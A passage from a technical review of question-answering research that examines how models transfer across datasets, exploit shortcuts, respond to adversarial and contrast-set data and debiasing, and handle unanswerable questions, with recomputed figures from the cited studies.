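| WikiHop | 52.9 | TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages | 12.6 |

Performance drops least between SearchQA and TriviaQA with Google snippets, which share a style of question and a kind of text. A model trained on SearchQA scored only 23.3 on SQuAD.

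Sharing a purpose helped less. HotpotQA and WikiHop both aim to test multi-hop reasoning over Wikipedia, but a HotpotQA model scored 10.2 on WikiHop. Talmor and Berant attribute this to WikiHop's questions, which are pairs of an entity and a relation instead of sentences. They note that further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples raised the score of a model trained on other datasets from 12.6 to 50.5. However, a model trained only on WikiHop scored 52.9, so the earlier training had no visible benefit. The recovery shows that BERT can learn WikiHop from WikiHop examples, but it isn't evidence that the model already had a multi-hop skill and was merely confused by the format.

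TriviaQA has several sets of documents for the same questions, so researchers could change the text and keep the questions. A model trained on Wikipedia pages scored 48.4 on Google snippets, 12 points lower than a model trained on snippets. A model trained on snippets scored 7 points lower on Wikipedia pages than a model trained on those pages.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the text more carefully. They repeated the process that produced SQuAD 1.1, with the same instructions, web interface and rate of pay, on four kinds of text: new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

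Scores on the new Wikipedia questions were, on average, within about 1.5 points of the original scores. This is good evidence that years of competition on one test set hadn't produced models that fit only that test. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on text from the *New York Times*, 14.0 on text from Reddit and 17.4 on text from Amazon.

To check whether the new questions were just harder, the researchers answered about 1,000 from each set themselves. They scored 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions and 92.1 on the Amazon ones, so the two sets were about equally easy for people. A large BERT model fell from 90.8 to 80.8 between the same two sets, and a version of BiDAF fell from 76.5 to 56.2.

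It is still unclear why models scored lower on the new datasets than on SQuAD. Miller and colleagues compared the types of answers, the grammatical distance between question and answer sentence, and the kind of reasoning required. In a sample of Amazon questions, 18.8% required outside knowledge to connect different wordings, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. But they estimated that such differences would account for only a small fraction of the drop in scores.

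The models' scores on SQuAD predicted their scores on the new sets well. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 extra points on the Amazon set, so the better models' scores dropped less between the two. Progress on SQuAD therefore carried over to the new sets, though every model remained well below the human score.

### Training on several datasets

If a model learns habits that suit one dataset, mixing several datasets should make those habits less useful. Talmor and Berant trained BERT on 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets and tested it on five smaller ones. On each test, it did nearly as well as a model trained on 75,000 examples from the best single source. The main advantage of mixing is that you don't need to know beforehand which source is best.

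Increasing the training mixture from 37,000 examples to 375,000 helped modestly. Talmor and Berant report an average relative gain of 26%, but much of this comes from DROP, where exact match rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The other four test sets gained between 8% and 17%.

Another test used a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage, which should catch a model that relies on matching words. A large BERT model scored 66.3 F1 after training on SQuAD alone and 73.1 after training on the 375,000 mixed examples. The mixture was several times larger than SQuAD, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

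*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six datasets and the organizers tested them on twelve others, six of which were kept secret from the teams. Every question had an answer in its passage, so a system couldn't earn points by declining to answer. The organizers' BERT system scored 76.3 F1 on the six training datasets and 61.8 on the twelve new ones. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, scored 84.1 and 72.5.

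Systems that did best on the datasets they were trained on generally did best on new ones too. Better pre-training seems to have mattered most, since the top three all used XLNet instead of BERT, and D-Net combined XLNet with another recent model. One team trained its model to remove signs of which dataset a question came from, hoping it would learn only what the datasets shared. This raised the large BERT system's score by 0.4 points.

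The team from Apple found that models fine-tuned on SearchQA or TriviaQA did poorly across the test sets, and that using fewer examples from these two datasets improved the overall result.

In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) mixed formats as well as datasets. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5, which writes its answers as text, on eight datasets in four formats: answers copied from a passage, answers in free wording, multiple choice, and yes or no. The mixed model averaged 60.7 on twelve test sets it hadn't trained on, while models trained on only one format averaged between 24.2 and 45.8.

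This comparison overstates the mixed model's advantage. Three of the twelve test sets have yes/no questions, and the models trained on other formats often didn't write "yes" or "no" at all. The multiple-choice model got 2.6% on one of these sets, where guessing "yes" or "no" at random would get about 50%. On the other nine test sets, the mixed model averages 56.4 and the multiple-choice model 54.4, so the mixed model's lead falls from 18 points to 2.

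The model trained on multiple-choice data was never trained to copy answers from passages, yet it scored 67.9 on Quoref, an extractive dataset, where the model trained on extractive data scored 64.7. The ability to find the right content seems to carry over fairly well between formats. Some of that ability presumably comes from T5's pre-training, but it is hard to know how much because Khashabi and colleagues don't report a score for T5 without question-answering training.

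Ways of responding carry over less well from one dataset to another. When Khashabi and colleagues left BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset, out of the training mixture, the model's score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. When they left out RACE, one of several multiple-choice datasets, the score on RACE fell only from 87.3 to 78.5.

SQuAD 2.0 was the only training dataset with unanswerable questions, and the model's score on it fell from 89.6 to 47.3 when it was left out of training. The same model scored 95.3 on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. If it did that well on the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0 and never declined a question, it would score about 47.6 overall. So it probably found nearly all the answers but almost never declined, and it scored lower than a program that always declines.

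### Does the kind of model or training matter?

A better model usually does better everywhere, which makes it hard to tell whether a method improves transfer in particular. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a fully fine-tuned model's average score on other datasets from its score on SQuAD. For a model $f$ with SQuAD score $H(f)$ and average score elsewhere $A(f)$,

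$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = A(f) - \beta(H(f))$$

Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD usually average 55 on other datasets. A model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 60 on the others then has an effective robustness of 5.

They applied this to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, comparing performance on SQuAD 1.1 with performance on 15 other datasets. Most differences between fine-tuned models had little effect on robustness. Different architectures followed the same curve, and larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 weren't consistently more robust than smaller ones. Methods that update only a small share of the parameters didn't noticeably improve robustness, and neither did two methods designed to improve it.

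Models without fine-tuning were clearly above the curve, whether or not their prompt contained a few solved examples. Fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. As the researchers increased the number of training examples for GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, the SQuAD score rose and effective robustness fell.

The model with the best SQuAD score did about as well on other datasets as the best model that only saw examples in its prompt, and it scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Its larger gap therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning made it worse at other datasets. A smaller gap is expected for a model that has never trained on SQuAD, because it has no advantage from that training to lose on other datasets. Much of what full fine-tuning adds is therefore specific to SQuAD, such as how long the answers should be or where annotators usually end them.

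The averages also hide differences between test sets. Higher SQuAD scores came with much smaller gains on SearchQA than on the other test sets, and most models without fine-tuning lost their robustness advantage there. On DROP, scores rose quickly only after a model passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. A researcher who tested the same models on only one of these datasets could reach quite different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

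### When both datasets allow the same shortcut

All of these studies treat a high score on another dataset as a good sign, but a model can do well on both datasets without reading any better if they allow the same shortcuts. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) warned in *Think Twice* that test sets from other sources might share the biases of the training data.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this with ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on the website Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five. They ranked the models by their exact-match scores on five other datasets, then by how much they depended on five shortcuts:

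- The answer shares words with the question.
- The answer is close to words from the question.
- The answer contains a rare word that is also in the question.
- The answer has a typical length.
- The answer is the first name, date or other entity of the right type.

Dependence on a shortcut was measured as the relative drop in accuracy from SQuAD validation questions where the shortcut works to those where it doesn't. If a model gets 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second, the drop is 10%. Averaged over the five shortcuts, the drop ranged from 3.6% for the best model to 7.2% for a small BERT.

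They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on pairs of models. Ten models form 45 pairs. If both rankings put the same model ahead in $C$ pairs and disagree in $D$ pairs, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{45}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For TriviaQA, the rankings agree on 40 pairs and disagree on 4, with one tie, which gives 0.81 after a small correction for the tie. The paper also prints 0.87 in a summary table, but its rankings give 0.81. For Natural Questions, the rankings agree on 24 pairs and disagree on 20, which gives 0.09.

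The table lists τ for each dataset when it is used as a test. The last column gives the average drop for RoBERTa-Large when it is trained on that dataset instead. AdversarialQA contains questions meant to mislead models.

| Dataset | As a test: τ with the shortcut ranking | As training data: average drop without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
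| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A model's rank on Natural Questions or SearchQA therefore gives almost no information about how much it depends on these shortcuts, and its rank on SQuAD itself is a better guide. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the first two datasets is the reason. SearchQA's text contains markers between snippets and Natural Questions contains references within the text, so the scores may partly measure how well a model handles these markers and references.

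Even when τ is high, the top-scoring model can be a bad choice. The model with the best NewsQA score had an average drop of 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the model that depended least on shortcuts.

Two random rankings of ten models would give a τ between about −0.5 and 0.5 roughly 95% of the time. The low values for SearchQA and Natural Questions are therefore compatible with no relationship, while the four high values are hard to attribute to chance. But ten models are too few to establish that TriviaQA, at 0.81, is a better test than SQuAD, at 0.70. Swapping the order of one pair of models changes τ by about 0.04, so the difference between the two datasets amounts to only two or three pairs.

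The last column suggests that training on TriviaQA or SearchQA makes a model about five times as dependent on shortcuts as training on SQuAD. This fits the Apple team's experience with the same two datasets. The factor of five may be too high, though, because the researchers always used SQuAD questions to measure dependence, and the same loss in points is a larger relative drop for a model that does badly on SQuAD. Losing three points is a 3.3% drop for a model that starts at 90% but a 7.5% drop for one that starts at 40%. Unfamiliar questions can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on NewsQA and Natural Questions were also tested on a dataset they weren't trained on and showed no such increase.

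A cross-dataset score is easier to interpret next to a shortcut's score on the same test. Sen and Saffari's model, trained on SQuAD, scored 48.7 on Natural Questions, while their rule of picking the first entity of the right type scored 35.9. On NewsQA, the model scored 41.1 and the rule only 11.3. The NewsQA score, though lower, is therefore better evidence that the model learned more than to pick an answer of the right type.

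Word matching is harder to rule out. Trischler and colleagues' word-matching rule found the right sentence for 35.4% of NewsQA questions. A program that used this rule, always chose the right words within the right sentence, and declined every unanswerable question would score about 41. A model is unlikely to do both of the last two perfectly, so the SQuAD model probably uses something besides word matching. Its NewsQA score isn't enough to show this, and a better test would use questions on which matching words leads to the wrong answer.

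## Can a dataset be built so that shortcuts do not pay?

One way to detect a model that answers by matching words is to add a sentence to the passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Adding such sentences to the training data should then make word matching an unreliable way to find the answer.

### Misleading sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF answered correctly on the original passage, but answered "Jeff Dean" after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end.

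A program drafted these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. For each question, the researchers used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the model's score the most.

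Adding a distracting sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but some of that drop comes from counting the worst of several attempts. When a single added sentence was chosen at random, people scored 89.2. When the added sentence caused one of the four main models to answer incorrectly, the model took its answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, which is good evidence that it was matching words.

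Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on the original data plus a copy with a misleading sentence added to each passage. Its F1 on altered passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost less than a point on ordinary ones. But the gain nearly vanished when they tested it on passages with the misleading sentence at the start and different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on these, compared with 34.3 without retraining.

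They conclude that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers, so the new examples had artefacts of their own. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) mentions a later version, AddSent-Diverse, which varies the sentences more to prevent this.

### Questions written to fool a model

People can come up with more varied traps than a program with about fifty sentence rules. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, asked crowd workers to write questions about SQuAD passages that a model would get wrong. The model answered each question immediately, and if its F1 was above 40, the worker had to try again. The researchers ran this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa as opponents and collected 10,000 training questions against each. (The three sets together make up AdversarialQA.)

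The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions of each kind.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

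Training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF helped nearly as much on the hardest test as training on questions written against RoBERTa itself, and it lowered scores on ordinary SQuAD far less. Mixing the questions with SQuAD avoided even that smaller loss. Compared with training on SQuAD alone, training RoBERTa on all of SQuAD plus the questions written against it raised its score on the hardest test from 26.7 to 45.9 and left its SQuAD score about the same, at 86.5.

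Some of the difficulty is specific to the one trained model that the questions were written against. That RoBERTa model scored 5.9 F1 on the test questions, because workers kept only questions it failed. Copies trained on the same data with different random settings averaged 26.7 F1 on the same questions.

Comparing these questions with SQuAD also can't separate the effect of the opposing model from differences between the workers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) by randomly assigning workers either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a model, BERT or ELECTRA, for a bonus of 15 cents per success. Both groups worked from the same pool of passages.

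The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with about 11,300 questions each for the BERT comparison. The table shows exact-match scores. The last two columns average results over the twelve datasets of the MRQA competition.

| Training questions | RoBERTa on questions written against RoBERTa | BERT, average of twelve datasets | RoBERTa, average of twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 33.2 | 43.9 |
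| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 23.4 | 38.0 |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved results on other adversarial questions but slightly worsened them on other datasets. Keeping only the questions that succeeded in fooling the model added almost nothing on the adversarial test and caused most of the loss on the other datasets. RoBERTa improved on DROP, from 24.4 to 38.1 with the random sample, but DROP's questions were also written to fool a model.

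One likely reason is that workers avoid the kinds of questions the model answers well. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 questions written to fool BERT and 50 questions that did fool it. A model trained on the last group gets little practice with dates. Another possible reason is that selecting questions that fooled the model also selects workers' mistakes, because a model that answers correctly counts as fooled if the worker marked the wrong answer.

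In both studies, the model that workers tried to fool stayed the same throughout. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, updated theirs after each of 20 rounds, though they used sentence pairs instead of questions. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that did or didn't follow from it.

Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, on a test that experts wrote about the same paragraphs. The adversarial data also had fewer artefacts. A model that saw only the workers' sentences guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. But extra training on the collected data did not improve results on two datasets about other texts, no matter how the researchers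 had collected it. Ten paragraphs may be too few to teach anything general.

The best evidence for using adversarial data at scale comes from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), which used a small set of human-written adversarial questions to generate a much larger one. A model trained with the generated questions did better on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, and people fooled it 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without them.

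### Small edits that change the answer

Adding a misleading sentence leaves the right answer unchanged. Another approach is to edit an example slightly so that the right answer changes but the clues a shortcut relies on stay the same. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call a group of such edits a contrast set. In one example, a passage describes a man named Tom as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model must judge whether he is likely to drink "every other night". The edited passage says that he "keeps very healthy habits". A model that judges from the question and the proposed answer alone will give the same verdict both times, so it will get one of them wrong.

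Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits without testing them against a model, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. On the edited questions, the model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP and from 70.5 to 55.4 on Quoref, and its accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. Human scores on Quoref fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so the edited questions are somewhat harder, but not by enough to explain the model's drop.

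Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. On ROPES, a dataset about applying a described cause and effect to a new situation, RoBERTa got 47.7% of the original questions and 32.5% of the edited ones right. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, it would get both right 15.5% of the time. It got both right 17.6% of the time, so a correct answer to the original barely predicted a correct answer to the edited version.

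Contrast sets can expose a model's failures but can't prove that it has none. Gardner and colleagues kept the sets out of training because a model might learn simple rules from the edits.

Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, trained on related questions. They started with a question from Natural Questions, such as "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?", whose answer is Trent Cotchin. A search system returned passages that nearly fit the question, including one about Jeff Hogg. A second model then wrote the question "Who captained the team in 1994?" to match that passage. They kept a new question only if at least five of six models agreed on its answer, and chose the one closest in wording to the original.

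Adding one such question per original raised exact match from 35.9 to 42.9 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and from 50.6 to 53.4 on HotpotQA. Scores on SQuAD and Natural Questions fell by less than a point. The gains came even though about a quarter of the generated examples in a sample of 100 were faulty. Adding the same number of generated questions about random Wikipedia passages lowered the BioASQ score to 32.6, so the gain didn't come just from more data.

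It is less clear that the pairing explains the gain. The new question comes with a new passage, so a model can often tell the two examples apart without noticing how the questions differ. A comparison set kept the original passage and changed only the question and answer, which should have pushed the model harder to read the question. Training on that set gave the worst result, 30.6 on BioASQ. But the researchers chose the least similar questions for it, so it doesn't cleanly test small edits either.

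Paranjape and colleagues also address an objection from Joshi and He, who found that training on a narrow range of edits can hurt performance on other kinds. They trained one model only on pairs that changed whom or what the question was about, and it improved on pairs that changed what the question asked. But on two outside sets of paired questions, among the pairs where it got the first question right, the share where it also got the second right fell by over four points. These results partly support the objection.

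### Multi-hop questions built from single steps

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote whole multi-hop questions at once, and most could be answered from one paragraph. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built multi-hop questions from existing single-step ones so that they could check each link. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

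They also give a condition for when skipping steps pays. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that it can guess the last step without the earlier answers with probability $r$. Working through all $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$, so a dataset rewards the full chain only if

$$r < p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$ and four steps, $p^k$ is 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step 70% of the time ($r = 0.7$) would do better by ignoring the rest of the question. The shortcut's advantage grows with longer chains, because $p^k$ shrinks with every step while $r$ stays the same.

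To keep $r$ low, the researchers removed the first answer from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the incomplete question to a strong model with the passages. If the model still found the answer, they discarded the pair. They also tested whether a model could answer the single-step questions without any passage, and added irrelevant paragraphs that were hard to rule out.

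The resulting dataset, MuSiQue, has about 25,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. A model limited to single-step reasoning scored 30 F1 points lower on them than a model without that limit, and the gap between people and models was three times as large as on earlier datasets. It is still in use in 2026, and in the version *ConRAG* describes, each question comes with 20 paragraphs.

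The filter may miss shortcuts that a stronger model could find. Combining questions also produces some that few people would ask, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"

### Balancing and filtering

Dataset builders can choose examples so that a clue no longer predicts the answer, instead of writing harder questions. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so the question alone isn't enough to determine the answer. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, removed examples that a model could easily answer.

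Filtered datasets haven't stayed hard for long. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that the first models scored 47% on HellaSwag and that the best scored 93% within a year or two. Much of that success had little to do with reading, since Chandak and colleagues' small model later scored 87% when given only the answer options. The filter had removed the clues that one model could use but left others that later models could use.

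A stronger filter would remove more of these clues, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that fully balanced data would teach a model nothing, not even default answers. A person asked in 2022 who the president of the United States is would say Joe Biden. The answer would be Donald Trump if the context were 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it were the first season of *The West Wing*. Models need such defaults because most text leaves much of its context unstated.

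This is a good argument against trying to remove every correlation, but a weaker one against removing a particular correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some shortcuts and improve results on new data. Removing one correlation worked in Matton and colleagues' experiment with users' opinions about maths solutions, because the researchers knew the clue and it had no bearing on whether a solution was correct. The share of anti-shortcut examples needed varies by shortcut, so equal numbers are not always the right target.

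### Discounting the shortcut during training

If a shortcut is known, it is also possible to leave the data alone and change the loss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that can use only the shortcut, such as matching words. They then train the main model in combination with it. If the main model gives answer $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the limited model gives it $b_i$, the combined probability is

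$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i\, b_i}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Training uses the loss on $\hat p$ and adjusts only the main model, which then answers test questions alone.

On a question with four possible answers, a main model that starts by giving each a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 on its own. If the limited model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11, so the main model learns little from this example. If the limited model instead gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and splits the rest evenly, the combined probability of the right answer is 0.033 and the loss is 3.40. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions on which the shortcut fails, and learning the shortcut would do little to lower its loss.

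Multiplying the probabilities assumes, as in Matton and colleagues' formula, that the shortcut and the rest of the evidence are independent once the answer is known. This is often only roughly true, since a careful reader also has reason to look at sentences that share words with the question. Clark and colleagues therefore tried letting the main model learn how much weight to give $b_i$ on each example, and they report a gain of 9 points on an adversarial question-answering test.

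The method works very well when the shortcut is simple and fully known. Ko and colleagues used the distribution of answer positions as the limited model when they trained BERT on questions whose answers were all in the first sentence. F1 on ordinary SQuAD rose from 37.5 to 81.6, almost exactly the score they got by shuffling the sentences.

Mikula and colleagues tested debiasing methods on a wider range of shortcuts in question answering. They found that these methods can make a model rely less on the chosen shortcut, but that the reduced reliance doesn't explain the models' gains on other datasets. A higher score on another dataset is therefore poor evidence that debiasing worked as intended.

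### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training applies a similar idea to large language models that change their answers when a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". It trains the model to respond the same way with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One matches the model's written answers, two match different parts of its internal activity, and one uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested answer.

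The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer before the question. All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also less likely to follow correct ones. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

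Training encouraged this behavior, since a model can minimize the loss by ignoring the suggestion entirely. Only 239 of the suggestions (20%) were correct, which is no better than random guessing among four options. It would also be hard for a model to do better by using the suggestions, because they come without supporting reasons. The model can recognize a correct one only if it has already learned something about the answer.

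Moving the cue exposed a problem similar to the one Jia and Liang found. When the suggestion came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of the errors the suggestion caused. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that match internal activity removed only 14 to 28%. Reinforcement learning on Llama depended least on position. Gupta and colleagues traced the remaining errors to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Resetting these heads to their state without the cue corrected 60 to 91% of the errors, so training had not removed the mechanism through which the cue affects the answer.

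To make the models more selective, one version of the training data kept the model's own answer as the target if it was right, corrected it if the suggestion was right, and dropped all other examples. The models still didn't learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and they resisted wrong suggestions less than before. Placing the cue at different positions in training helped the models handle changes in its position but didn't make them more selective.

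Rewarding correct answers directly may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and rewarded the model for correct answers whether or not the cue was right. The models kept their performance when the cue was right.

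## What do unanswerable questions teach a model?

A model can learn to answer every question, and answerable training questions won't correct this. If every question in the dataset has an answer, any probability the model gives to "no answer" leaves less for the right answer and raises the loss. That would explain why UnifiedQA seemed almost never to decline to answer after training without SQuAD 2.0.

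### How a model learns to decline

In SQuAD 2.0, 43,498 of the 130,319 training questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested give a probability to "no answer" as well as to the possible stretches of text, and training on these questions raises the no-answer probability. At test time, a model declines to answer if that probability is above a threshold, which the researchers chose to give each model its best F1 on the development set.

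In "Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD", models declined to answer when the probability they gave to "no answer" passed a threshold tuned on the development set. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable output. The paper suggests that the mix of questions may be the reason, since a third of the training questions are unanswerable but about half of the test questions are. Suppose a model gives "no answer" a probability of one third, and this is accurate for the training mix. The odds that the question is unanswerable are then 1 to 2. Unanswerable questions are about twice as common relative to answerable ones in the test, so the odds there are about even. The model should therefore decline on the test at a probability of about one third, or lower if its best answer might be wrong. A threshold chosen this way suits only one mix of questions, and developers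 rarely know what mix their users will ask.

The best system scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions written by people. Humans scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0. The same system scored 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, but it did much better when trained and tested with unanswerable questions made by a program. It scored 83.0 when the program paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when the program swapped names, numbers and antonyms into existing questions. A model can evidently learn to spot one kind of unanswerable question without learning to check whether a text supports an answer.

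### Negation as a giveaway

The human-written questions also contain clues. Sen and Saffari negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and kept the original answer as the reference. A low score is good because it means the model rarely repeats the original answer. The last two columns show what share of the training questions containing "n't" or "never" are unanswerable.

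| Dataset | F1, all original questions | F1, answerable originals | F1, negated questions | "n't": unanswerable | "never": unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 14% | 6% |

Sen and Saffari compare the negated scores with the first column and conclude that the SQuAD model gives the original answer less than 3% of the time, and the other four models between 48% and 94% of the time. But the negated scores almost certainly cover only answerable questions. If they covered all questions, a SQuAD model that declined every one would score about 50, and a model that answered every one would have to be wrong nearly every time to score 2.0. The other four models keep 79 to 98% of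 their second-column scores when the questions are negated, so they ignore negation even more than Sen and Saffari report.

The SQuAD model seems to be the exception, but its training data suggests a simpler explanation than an understanding of negation. Only a third of all SQuAD 2.0 training questions are unanswerable, compared with 85% of those containing "n't", so "n't" is about 11 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. By the formula that Matton and colleagues derived for users' opinions, adding "n't" to a question that otherwise looks 10% likely to be unanswerable raises that likelihood to 56%. A model could get the SQuAD model's score of 2.0 just by declining questions that contain a negation. Sen and Saffari attribute the result to an annotation artefact and conclude that none of the five datasets prepares a model to understand negation.

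They are probably right, but the test can't confirm it. Most passages don't say who *wasn't* the Norse leader, so declining is sensible whether or not the model understood the question. A better test would use negated questions that the passage does answer, such as which country never signed a treaty. A model relying on the word "never" would decline those too. The clue also applies to few unanswerable questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand, only 9 depended on adding or removing a negation, while 21 swapped a name, number or date, and 20 used an antonym.

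### Unanswerable questions of another kind

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested whether the ability to decline to answer carries over to new questions. They fine-tuned a large BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and asked it simple "where" and "when" questions about single sentences. The sentence "John was born in New York" doesn't answer "Where did John marry?", but "New York" is a tempting wrong answer because it is a place. "When was John born?" should be easier to decline, because the sentence contains no date.

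The table shows F1 scores. For the last two columns, the researchers first trained the model on MNLI's sentence pairs.

| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| New, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| New, unanswerable, tempting answer | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| New, unanswerable, no tempting answer | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

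The model that declined 78% of SQuAD's own unanswerable questions declined only 21 to 28% of the new ones. SQuAD's question writers had to make sure the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer, so the model had little practice with questions that lack one, such as "When was John born?" But this can't explain why the model did even worse on new questions that had a tempting answer. Part of the problem may be that the cut-off for declining was suited to SQuAD paragraphs, not single sentences.

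Training on MNLI first helped a lot, probably because it taught the model to recognise when a text leaves something open. The two-label version has the same sentence pairs but doesn't teach this, because it gives one label both to pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and to pairs where it neither follows from nor contradicts it. With this version, most of the gain on the new unanswerable questions disappeared, even though the model scored highest on SQuAD itself. Choosing training data by SQuAD score alone would therefore have meant worse results on the new questions.

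### Teaching a large model to say "I don't know"

In SQuAD, whether a question is answerable depends only on the passage, so the right label is the same for every model. But when a large language model answers from memory, the right label also depends on what that model has stored.

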